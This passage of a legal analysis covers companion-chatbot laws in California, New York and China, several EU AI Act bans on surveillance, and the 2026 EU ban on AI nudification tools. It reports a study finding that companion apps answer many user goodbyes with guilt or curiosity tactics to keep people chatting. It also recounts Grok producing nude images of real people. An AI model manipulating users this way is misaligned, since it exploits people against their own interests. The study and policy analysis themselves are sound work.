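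The definition therefore depends on what a chatbot can do, not on what its maker sells it for. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. They think it requires a chatbot to be able to recall a user's past interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243 doesn't mention storing a user's history. If memory is required, a company could avoid the law by removing memory from its chatbot, even if people talked to the chatbot for hours every night.

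New York's law, in force since November 2025, has a narrower definition. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a lasting human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the word "and" joins these features, the definition excludes a chatbot that asks how the user feels only when the user brings it up, even if it declares its love for the user.

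The exclusions differ as well.

| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service bots | Excluded if used only for that | Excluded if used solely for that |
| Work and research tools | Excluded if used only for listed purposes, such as productivity | Excluded if "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help |
| Game characters | Excluded if they can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sex or anything outside the game | No exclusion |
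| Smart speakers | Excluded if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotions | No exclusion |

An earlier version of the California bill excluded only customer service bots, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even with the longer list of exclusions, Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that the definition may cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with fairly innocent purposes. The word "only" makes this more likely, because a bank's help bot that can also chat with a customer about his divorce is arguably no longer used only for customer service.

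This breadth does little harm because the duties are light, and few people would object if a recipe assistant gave a suicidal user the number of a helpline. In California, a company must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if they could reasonably think it was. It must also have a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knows are minors, it must take steps against sexual content and remind them every three hours to take a break. In New York, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) require a similar suicide procedure and regular reminders to all users that they aren't talking to a human.

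### Stricter laws for children

Both states passed a second law in 2026. California's SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, keeps the definition in SB 243 but replaces its rules for minors. Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). By default, a child may chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

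New York's second law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers any generative AI system that people use through ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes practically every modern chatbot. The law bars companies from offering twelve listed types of unsafe feature to anyone they know is under 18 or whose age they haven't checked by an approved method. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

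Several of the twelve are plainly dangerous, such as promoting suicide or telling a child to keep the conversations secret. Others are normal parts of conversation. A chatbot may not present anything as its personal opinion, so it could break the law by telling a pupil, "I think your second draft is better". It also may not use "flattery or sycophancy". Conlon and Schwardmann found that all 102 language models they surveyed favoured the user's own leaning, which suggests that this ban could affect many products. Adam's Law more carefully targets praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context".

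Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said New York's wording leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify this. Until then, a cautious company may keep teenagers off its chatbot, including those who only want help with homework.

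### China's rules on emotional interaction

China published a draft regulation on human-like AI at the end of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, said the regulation's effect would depend on whether it covered only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots. The final version, which took effect on 15 July 2026, is closer to covering only companions.

China's rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research if these don't involve such interaction.

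The American laws from 2025 mainly require warnings and crisis procedures. China also regulates the relationship between user and chatbot, for adults as well as children. Providers may not indulge users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or damage their relationships with real people. They also may not emotionally manipulate users into making unreasonable decisions against their own interests. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display reminders that the content comes from AI. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members.

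Unlike the European ban on manipulation, these rules don't require significant harm, but they rely on concepts that are hard to measure. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may be dependent on it or just enjoy it, and it would be hard to show that a chatbot damaged a friendship. The same article also bans content that endangers national honour or violates "socialist core values", a restriction unrelated to loneliness or manipulation. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, although the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

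### Four products under the definitions

The table applies the definitions to four products. The California column covers both of its laws, since they share a definition.

| Product | California | New York, 2025 law | New York, 2026 law | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant used as a friend | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Covered | Arguable |
| Game character with a long memory | Probably covered if it can talk about life outside the game | Covered only if designed as a companion with all three features | Covered | Covered if it offers ongoing emotional interaction |
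| Tutoring bot | Doubtful | Probably not covered | Covered, with a possible exemption if it can't leave its subject | Normally excluded |
| Smart speaker | Excluded if it can't sustain a relationship | Usually lacks the features | Covered if it uses generative AI for conversation | Normally not covered |

General assistants matter most because so many people use them. California legislators named a law on companion chatbots after a boy who had used ChatGPT, which suggests that they thought the definition covered it. According to a California State Senate press release, the law is meant to ensure that no other child dies because of a chatbot. Under New York's 2025 law, a company can argue that it designs and markets its assistant mainly for research and efficiency, even if many users treat it as a friend. In China, whether the rules cover a general assistant depends on whether "work assistant"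 refers to how a company describes a product or how the product behaves. The second reading fits the rules' purpose better, since the description doesn't change how attached a user becomes.

A game character can change category as the technology improves. A shopkeeper who discusses only swords is harmless, and California excludes it. If the shopkeeper runs on a language model, remembers that the player's parents are divorcing and can talk about it, it can meet the same needs as a companion app, and California's exclusion sensibly does not cover it. New York's 2026 law goes much further, because it bans suggesting to a minor that a chatbot is a "real or fictional" human. Read literally, that would cover almost any human character in a game who holds open-ended conversations.

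The rules for tutoring bots are the clearest example of a law covering too much. New York's 2026 law bars a tutoring bot from claiming a professional relationship with a pupil, though that is roughly what a tutor has. The bot also can't use personal information from an earlier session, so it couldn't adapt a lesson to a pupil's dyslexia unless it was told about the dyslexia again. It couldn't play Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson either. California's Adam's Law exempts colleges that offer chatbots solely for education, but it doesn't exempt schools, which have most of the children. It does let a chatbot remember educational settings.

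California's exclusion for smart speakers achieves very little because it applies only to speakers that don't sustain a relationship across several interactions, and those would mostly fall outside the definition anyway. The law covers newer speakers with a memory and a warm manner, and it should, because a lonely person can become attached to a voice at least as easily as to text.

### When users say goodbye

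Some companion apps try to stop people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. The researchers searched three collections of conversations for 60 common goodbyes, such as "gtg" (got to go). Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained one, and the share was above 50% among highly engaged users.

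The researchers then tested six of the most popular companion apps, including Replika and Character.ai. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app and say goodbye, then they examined the app's reply. The apps responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), while others offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the chatbot had supposedly taken. The test can't show how the apps treat someone after months of daily conversation, because the simulated users had only just started talking.

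In the researchers' experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would give up the app, so a company that uses them may eventually lose customers.

Most of the laws don't prohibit a chatbot from pressing users to stay when they say goodbye. A few extra minutes of chatting is not a significant harm under the EU AI Act, and it isn't self-harm, violence or crime under the Texas Act. California's SB 243 and New York's 2025 law probably cover the apps but don't restrict how a chatbot may reply to a goodbye. In California, an app can remind a teenager to take a break after three hours and still press her to stay when she tries to leave.

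The 2026 laws come closer to covering these tactics. Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging a child from taking breaks, which describes the guilt tactic well. New York's second law bans "emotional appeals" to minors. The selfie is harder to fit under either law, because it arouses curiosity without openly pressing the user to stay. These rules don't protect adults whose age the company has checked, although the tactics worked on adults in the experiments.

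China has the most direct rule. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. The rule also protects adults and covers appeals to curiosity as well as guilt, if an ordinary "goodbye" counts as a request to leave. Latham & Watkins thinks the regulation is unlikely to apply to providers outside China, so it probably won't affect the American apps.

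A rule like this could apply to every chatbot, so lawmakers wouldn't need to define a companion. There is no good reason for a tutoring chatbot or smart speaker to make users feel guilty for leaving. The main exception would be for users who seem to be in danger. If someone says goodbye in a way that suggests suicide, the chatbot should keep talking. China separately requires providers to intervene when they detect a threat to life.

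### Suing without a definition

In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, arguing that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, as Levy reports. Such laws generally ban unfair or deceptive business practices whatever the product, so the states don't have to prove that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot. But they have to persuade a court that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is less certain to succeed than showing that the company failed to display a required warning.

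The definition is more likely to matter in private lawsuits. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas Act, and New York's two laws also rely on the attorney general. But SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation claim their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If an injured user sues the maker of a general assistant, the court may first have to decide whether the assistant is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The user's chat history could be the best evidence that it is.

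## Bans on social scoring, crime prediction, face scraping and live face recognition

Four more bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act concern how governments and companies watch and judge people. Each depends on a qualifying word or condition, such as "solely" or "real-time", so a small change to a system can take it outside the ban.

| Ban | Qualifying words | Example inside the ban | Similar system outside it |
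|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring, Article 5(1)(c) | "unrelated" contexts, or "unjustified or disproportionate" treatment | A benefit-fraud score that uses claimants' social media | A benefit-fraud score that uses declared income |
| Crime prediction, Article 5(1)(d) | "solely" | A list of likely burglars based on age, address and car | A map of streets where burglary is likely |
| Face databases, Article 5(1)(e) | "untargeted" | Copying every face on a social network | Copying the faces of a chosen group |
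| Live face recognition, Article 5(1)(h) | "real-time", "publicly accessible spaces", "law enforcement" | Police identify everyone entering a concert | Police search the video after the concert |

These conditions largely result from a compromise. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by or for public authorities and did not ban crime prediction or face scraping. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for wider bans. Its version of the crime prediction ban left out "solely" and mentioned location and past offences, and its ban on live face recognition had no exceptions. National governments wanted to keep some of these tools for their police, and the final text falls between their position and Parliament's.

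### Social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected". It also applies if the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

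Without these two conditions, the ban would cover almost any risk score. The European Commission counts selecting someone for an extra inspection as worse treatment, even if the inspection does no harm. Personal characteristics include income, address and health. The ban also covers private companies. In recital 31, the legislators say they didn't want to stop lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose.

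Suppose a welfare agency scores claimants to decide whose files to inspect for fraud. If it uses relevant, lawfully collected data, such as declared income, the Commission would normally allow the score. If the agency adds claimants' social media behaviour or their spouses' nationality, the ban can apply. In one of the Commission's examples, which resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a tax authority scores parents on criteria such as low income and dual nationality, then stops their benefits and demands repayment, leaving many families deep in debt.

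The Act's first condition concerns where the data came from, but the Commission mostly considers whether the data are relevant. Tax records come from a different context than a benefit claim, yet they are plainly relevant to whether a claimant has hidden income. The Commission's approach is more practical, but people can disagree about relevance. The Commission sees no apparent connection between a jobseeker's chronic illness and a decision about employment support, although illness may be the reason someone needs that support. It also says authorities may use data on how refugees behaved in a camp to decide on their resettlement or employment. A refugee denied a job for breaking camp rules could reasonably call that social scoring.

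The Commission gives weight to national laws that specify which data an agency may use. This helps careful agencies, but a government could also pass a law that allows the use of intrusive data and rely on it as a defence. That law would still have to comply with EU law, and the Commission expects providers and deployers to show that their scoring is legitimate.

The ban on social scoring does not cover ordinary credit scores if they rely on income, spending and other financial circumstances. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it also does not cover insurance risk scores and fraud detection if the data are relevant and the safeguards proportionate. An online shop may also offer faster refunds to customers who seldom return goods, since everyone else keeps the standard process. But if the shop sold its customers' scores to landlords, who then turned away people with many returns, the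 ban would probably apply.

Courts had already stopped some scoring systems under other laws, without needing to decide whether two social contexts were unrelated. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for flagging possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. Poland abandoned a system for profiling unemployed people after a court ruled it unconstitutional.

### Crime prediction

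Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. The reason given in recital 42 is that people should be judged on what they have actually done. The Commission's examples include a police tool that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score.

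The word "solely" seems to make the ban on crime prediction easy to avoid. The ban prevents a police force from ranking residents as likely burglars by their age, address, debts and type of car. But if the supplier adds one objective fact, such as whether a number-plate camera recorded the person's car near a burglary, then, taken literally, the ranking no longer relies solely on profiling.

The Commission tries to prevent this by requiring any added element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". An authority could check this by removing the added fact and rerunning the ranking. If the same hundred people stayed at the top, the fact would matter little. But the Commission's phrase isn't in the Act, so a supplier could argue that one relevant fact is enough.

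The article also exempts AI that supports a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity", so the police need grounds for suspicion before they use the software. In one of the Commission's examples, two people have discussed buying weapons in dark web chat groups, and the police use AI to combine information about their vehicles with place-based predictions. In another, a judge deciding whether to detain an accused person uses a tool that considers age group, income and employment status. The exception makes sense in the first case, but in the second the accused may still be detained partly because he is young and unemployed.

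Place-based prediction falls outside the ban because it doesn't assess a particular person. The Commission accepts that crime prediction can help police forces with few resources, and many place-based tools, such as a customs map of likely smuggling routes, seem harmless. But officers sent to a flagged street will stop the people who live there. They may also record more crime because they are present, which can make the street look riskier in the next prediction. The Commission warns that historical crime data can reinforce bias, yet the high-risk list doesn't mention place-based tools either.

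If police use a neighbourhood's score in a resident's profile, the Commission treats the prediction as one about a person. However, it sets no minimum size for a place, so a prediction for a single house with two occupants could count as place-based even though it is effectively about those two people.

The ban also doesn't cover administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations. A country can't avoid the ban just by relabelling an offence as administrative, because the EU's Court of Justice also considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

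### Face databases and Clearview AI

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". Scraping means copying material automatically. The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner.

Its main example is an unnamed company that closely resembles Clearview AI, an American firm that sells face searches to police. The company's software copies pictures of faces from sites such as Facebook and YouTube, sometimes with the person's name. It converts each face into a mathematical description. When a customer uploads a photograph, the software converts that too and looks for a match.

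The ban may have a limited effect on Clearview, even though legislators plainly had this kind of business in mind. It covers building a database but not searching one. The Commission also excludes databases that companies built before February 2025 and no longer expand with AI scraping. The Act generally applies to a foreign company only if it supplies its system in the EU or someone uses the results there, so it probably wouldn't cover American police searching for a European tourist in an American city.

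Data protection law covers more of this conduct. The Commission says that no legal basis in that law could justify untargeted scraping for face recognition. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview between 2022 and 2024, and the Dutch fine was €30.5 million. The AI Act sets higher maximum fines and also applies to suppliers of the scraping tool.

The ban on face scraping covers only "untargeted" scraping, so it doesn't apply to scraping aimed at particular people or a pre-defined group. This usefully allows police to look for victims of human trafficking in online adverts. But it also doesn't stop a government from collecting the faces of 5,000 named activists, who would have more reason to worry than if their pictures were among billions of others. The legislators justified the ban partly by the "feeling of mass surveillance", which may explain why it doesn't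 address surveillance of smaller groups.

A company might instead build a general database through a long series of targeted searches, one town or profession at a time. The Commission would apply the ban if the result is "functionally the same" as untargeted scraping. That test is sensible, but it doesn't settle how many towns or professions a company can add before its database counts as general.

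The Commission is less strict about search engines that take a photograph and look for the same face online. It considers this targeted scraping and doubts that the matches form a "database", yet it also says that a database can be temporary or decentralised. A service that answers within seconds probably relies on an index of faces built beforehand.

In paragraph 234, the Commission also excludes collections of faces used only to train or test AI models without identifying anyone. Researchers need such collections, for example to check whether a medical tool works on different skin colours. But the exclusion is hard to reconcile with paragraph 226, where it is enough that a database "can be used for facial recognition". Anyone with a face recognition program could turn many training collections into searchable databases. Whether such a collection is excluded then depends on what its owner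 does with the pictures, which an outsider can't see.

Under paragraph 234, the ban also fails to cover scraping voices, although a voice can identify a person too. Nor does it cover scraping without AI, so a company could download every profile picture with a conventional program and use AI only afterwards to sort the faces. An authority could argue that the sorting software creates the database, but the company would have grounds to dispute this.

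### Live face recognition

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. This usually means comparing the faces of passers-by with a database of known people. The ban covers only use, so companies may still sell the systems.

Police may use live face recognition to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, which do not include shoplifting. The member state must also have passed a law allowing it, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

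"Publicly accessible" covers shops, stations and concerts with paid tickets, but not border checkpoints, prisons or websites. "Law enforcement" is narrower. If a stadium scans visitors' faces for suspects at the request of police and under their supervision, the ban applies. If the stadium runs the same scan on its own behalf to keep out people it has barred, the ban doesn't apply, though data protection law does.

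The hardest term to apply is "real-time". The Act counts identification after "limited short delays" as real-time, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds. According to the Commission, a delay is too long to count as real-time at least when the person has probably left "the place where the biometric data was taken".

This makes the lawful delay depend on how fast people move. Commuters may leave a station within five minutes, so police who search the recording after ten could call the search retrospective. At a three-hour rally in a square, a search after ten minutes would still be live. A march is harder to classify because a marcher soon leaves the camera's view but stays in the crowd. A delay of a minute or two could be enough if "the place" means the street corner, but police would have to wait for hours if it means the whole march.

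One reason to treat live searches more strictly, which the legislators give in recital 32, is that police who act on a match immediately have little chance to check or correct it. The legislators also worry that face recognition will discourage people from attending demonstrations, but this concern applies almost as much to later searches, because people may also stay at home if police will identify them the next day.

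The high-risk rules will require safeguards for retrospective searches by police, including authorisation, but these rules apply only from December 2027. Until then, neither the ban nor those safeguards cover a search that isn't "real-time", although data protection law for the police still applies.

### The dispute in Hungary

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament made it easier for police to ban Pride marches and made attending a banned march a petty offence, with fines of up to €500. It also let police use face recognition for every petty offence. Previously they could use it only for those punishable with imprisonment, as the Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) explained in their *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur*. Marchers who cover their faces to avoid being recognised commit a crime.

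Police can take a still image from their video of a march and send it to a central system. The system compares the face with a register that includes identity card, passport and driving licence photos and returns the five closest matches. An officer then decides which of them may be the suspect.

Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, writing for four civil liberties groups, argue in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* that this breaks Article 5(1)(h). Police can open a petty offence case on the spot and, as the groups understand it, connect directly to the system during a march. They could then identify people within moments, which would count as "real-time".

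The groups acknowledged that they were making assumptions about how the police work. The authorities refused to tell the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union the software's accuracy, capacity or processing speed. That speed may determine whether the ban applies. A Commission spokesperson said that legality would depend on whether police used live or retrospective recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped create the Act, thought Hungary's law appeared to allow live use at Pride, which he considered clearly prohibited.

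The second dispute is about "law enforcement", which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences. Hungary could say that attending a banned march is only a petty offence. Simon and colleagues reply that Hungarian law applies police data protection rules to such cases and that the fines are meant to punish. Their argument is persuasive, because if petty offences fell outside the definition, police could use live recognition on a peaceful marcher but not on a shoplifter.

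No court is known to have decided either question. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now*, several hundred thousand people joined Budapest Pride in June 2025 despite the ban, and police chose not to pursue them, citing legal uncertainty. Before the march, nearly 50 rights groups had urged the Commission to act, and some appealed again that October over a march in Pécs, according to EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025).

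In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that using face recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester violated his right to private life. The court considered safeguards especially important for live recognition, but its objection was not limited to live use.

Hungary's government changed in May 2026, and police allowed that year's Budapest Pride. Czene's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026) notes that the law behind the 2025 ban was still in force on the day of the march, and Kárpáti's *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok* reports that the face recognition powers were too. On 13 October, parliament voted by 139 to 51 to soften the child protection law on which the ban rested, though human rights advocates still saw important gaps, according to Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026).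 It is unclear whether police can still use face recognition for petty offences.

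## The 2026 European ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent

None of the original eight bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act targeted "nudifiers", tools that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of that person naked.

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its AI assistant, Grok, to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors, which caused an international outcry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). X then blocked the function. Many users had also asked Grok to put women in bikinis or underwear, and the new ban treats those pictures differently from nude images.

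### What the older laws covered

The ban on manipulation doesn't help a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered, because nobody influenced any decision of hers.

Other EU laws dealt with parts of the problem. Data protection law applies to photographs of identifiable people, and Biometric Update describes a joint statement in which 61 privacy authorities reminded developers of AI image tools to obey existing law. But data protection law exempts individuals who act for purely personal reasons. The risk duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to the largest online platforms, so they covered Grok on X but not a small undressing website.

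A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to make sexual deepfakes a crime by June 2027, but only where someone makes the picture available to the public and serious harm is likely. The directive covers people who spread such pictures but not the company that sold them the tool.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI did not include a ban on AI tools that make sexual images without consent, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. On 13 March 2026, the Council added a ban to its negotiating position, covering nudifier apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Parliament's amendments, adopted on 26 March, focused on intimate images made without consent. The final text covers both non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and sets out its conditions in more detail than either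 draft. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

### What the output must show

Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate certain material. The legislators explain its terms in recital 12 of the amending regulation.

| Element | Wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
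| Realism | "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" | Cartoons and physically impossible bodies |
| Person | "an identifiable natural person" | People who don't exist |
| Content | The person's "intimate parts", or the person in "sexually explicit activities" | Partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts |
| Consent | No consent "for that generation or manipulation" | Pictures the person agreed to |

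Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A woman who has posted a nude photograph of herself or agreed to a different picture hasn't consented to a new one. Doctors may still use AI to depict an unconscious patient's body for diagnosis or treatment if they comply with medical and data protection law.

Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 directive. It applies regardless of consent, and the child need not be identifiable or even real. National law may allow some activities under a "without right" defence. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting such material, gives certain criminal investigations and authorised tests of AI systems as examples.

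### Who breaks the ban

On their own, these two points would ban almost every capable image generator, because a user can supply a face and ask for a naked body. Article 5(1a) narrows them by setting separate conditions for providers and deployers.

A provider breaks the ban by selling or supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The maker of an undressing app can't avoid the ban by adding a tool for trying on clothes, though that might work under the "sole intent" wording in Texas.

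A provider with no such purpose can also break the ban, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works.
- Users can get it without "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

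In recital 12, the European Union suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and letting people report abuse. The Commission's guidelines on manipulation contain a similar exception for careful companies, but companies can rely on this one with more confidence because it is in the law itself.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that designs posters with an image generator that has weak safeguards therefore doesn't break the ban, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude.

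The ban also has a large gap because the Act's definition of "deployer" excludes anyone using AI in a "personal non-professional activity". A boy who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph for fun therefore seems not to be a deployer, although Stanciuc reports that the ban covers anyone who uses an app this way. An authority could argue that abusing another person's image is not a purely personal matter. If that argument fails, the ban covers the company behind an undressing app but not most of its customers, and only other laws, mainly criminal law, can apply to them.

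### Five cases

| Case | Has the provider broken the ban? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated undressing app | Yes | Its intended purpose |
| General image model whose filters users sometimes defeat | Depends | How easily the filters fail and how the provider responds |
| Open-weight model that a third party has altered | The third party probably has, the original developer probably not | How big the alteration was |
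| Photo editor | Not by offering ordinary retouching | Whether an edit exposes more of the body |
| Tool that puts someone in revealing clothes | Usually not | Whether intimate parts are visible |

The ban fits the undressing app well. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's advertising, so a site can't avoid the ban by calling itself an "outfit editor" while it advertises before-and-after nudes. The legislators also expect a system intended for intimate pictures to collect and demonstrate consent reliably. A site doesn't do that by telling customers to upload only pictures of people who have agreed and having them tick a box to confirm it, because the people in the pictures never see the box. An adult performer could still use a service that checks her identity and makes pictures only of her.

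Grok is a general assistant, so its provider could say that undressing people in pictures was never its intended purpose. If the ban had applied at the time, the other route would probably have covered Grok anyway. The outcome was reproducible, since thousands of people got the pictures by typing a request, and they didn't have to modify anything. X has now blocked the function, so a case would depend on how well the block works.

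Anyone can download and change an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight image model that refuses to draw nudes, and a stranger trains it further on pornography and offers the result as an undressing app. The stranger is the provider of a system with a prohibited purpose. The original developer can argue that the stranger made a significant technical modification.

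The developer has another argument. Article 5 bans AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only a component of a system, so the ban may not cover a bare file of weights. The legislators clearly meant to include some open releases, since they mention them when they discuss corrective measures. A model packaged with a program for making pictures is easy to classify as a system. But the stranger could publish only a small add-on file that teaches the model to draw a particular woman naked, and then make the same argument. Exempting his file would be hard to defend, because anyone with the skill to use it could do the same harm as with an app.

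Under Article 5(1b), changing an existing intimate picture counts as manipulation only if the change increases the exposure of intimate parts or alters the nature of the sexual activity. A photographer may therefore use AI to brighten a nude portrait, but removing a blur or a black bar counts as manipulation. Editing software that can replace a dress with bare skin also needs safeguards, like any other image generator.

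The exclusion also exempts some cruel edits from the ban. The legislators list changing the background and adding a text heading as harmless. A man could use AI to change the background of his former girlfriend's nude photograph to her office and add her name, and the edit would not count as manipulation under the ban. Publishing the picture might well break another law.

Read literally, the exclusion might cover the most familiar sexual deepfakes, in which software puts one woman's face on another woman's body in a pornographic video. The body is no more exposed than before, and the activity hasn't changed. A court should reject this reading, because the woman whose face was added now appears exposed when she wasn't before. The software has also generated a new video of her, and Article 5(1b) limits only the word "manipulation", not generation. Still, the drafters could have avoided the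 doubt by mentioning changes of identity.

Pictures of people in revealing clothes usually fall outside the ban. Recital 12 lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. An AI picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini shows none of these. A picture of her in a thong could fall within the ban because it exposes the buttocks, and one in a wet, see-through shirt is harder to classify. The ban doesn't cover many of the pictures that people made with Grok without the consent of the women shown.

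Legislators meant the exclusion to spare uses such as online shops' try-on tools, but the consent condition already spares many of these uses, since a customer trying on a swimsuit normally uploads her own photograph and can agree to the result. A better reason for the exclusion is that without it, general image-editing tools would have to check consent whenever someone changed a person's clothes. Legislators could have avoided this problem by covering pictures that clearly sexualise someone, though "sexualise" would be harder to apply than a list of body parts.

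### How good a filter has to be

The legislators use "reliably prevent" in the article, but in recital 12 they accept a different standard, safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. A filter that stops 99% of attempts greatly reduces that likelihood, but few victims would call it reliable. A user who makes 100 independent attempts would still have about a 63% chance of getting at least one prohibited picture (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a million attempts by all users would produce about 10,000.

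"Reproducible" is open to dispute for the same reason. It might mean that the same request works nearly every time, or that a persistent user eventually gets the image. The second meaning seems closer to the law's purpose, since the victim suffers equally whether the image took one attempt or fifty. But almost every image generator would then meet this condition, so whether the ban applied would depend on the safeguards.

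What counts as "reasonable" depends on the system. The legislators also say that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so a filter that is adequate today may not be in two years. This suits a fast-moving technology better than a fixed list of measures would. But a small developer may not know what the best companies are doing, because those companies have good reasons not to publish details of their filters.

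"Significant technical modification" is the phrase with the least certain meaning. Rewording a request to get past a filter modifies nothing, so the provider has to guard against it. Retraining a model on thousands of pictures is probably significant. A user who switches off a filter by deleting one line of code falls between these cases, because the change is tiny but removes the whole safeguard. The better reading seems to be that "significant" refers to the effort involved, which makes the provider responsible for a filter that anybody can delete. On that reading, a modification can stop being significant as AI coding tools make it easier.

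The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the guidelines are final, providers have to comply without an official interpretation of these words.

### Banning the tool or the picture

The United Kingdom also targets the tools, but through criminal law. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on the country's new offences. The images are called "purported" because they only appear to be photographs of the victim.

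Other British laws apply to the pictures themselves. In England and Wales, it is a crime to create such a picture of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. English law treats a person covered only by underwear as in an intimate state, so these offences can cover pictures that the European ban leaves out. It is less clear whether a picture of someone in a bikini counts, because a bikini covers as little as underwear but people wear it in public.

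The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of identifiable people online without consent, including AI forgeries that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. For pictures of adults, the publisher must also have intended harm or caused it. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

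The table applies these laws to a picture of an adult.

| Conduct | EU AI Act | United Kingdom | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a tool built to make such pictures | Banned | A crime | Not covered |
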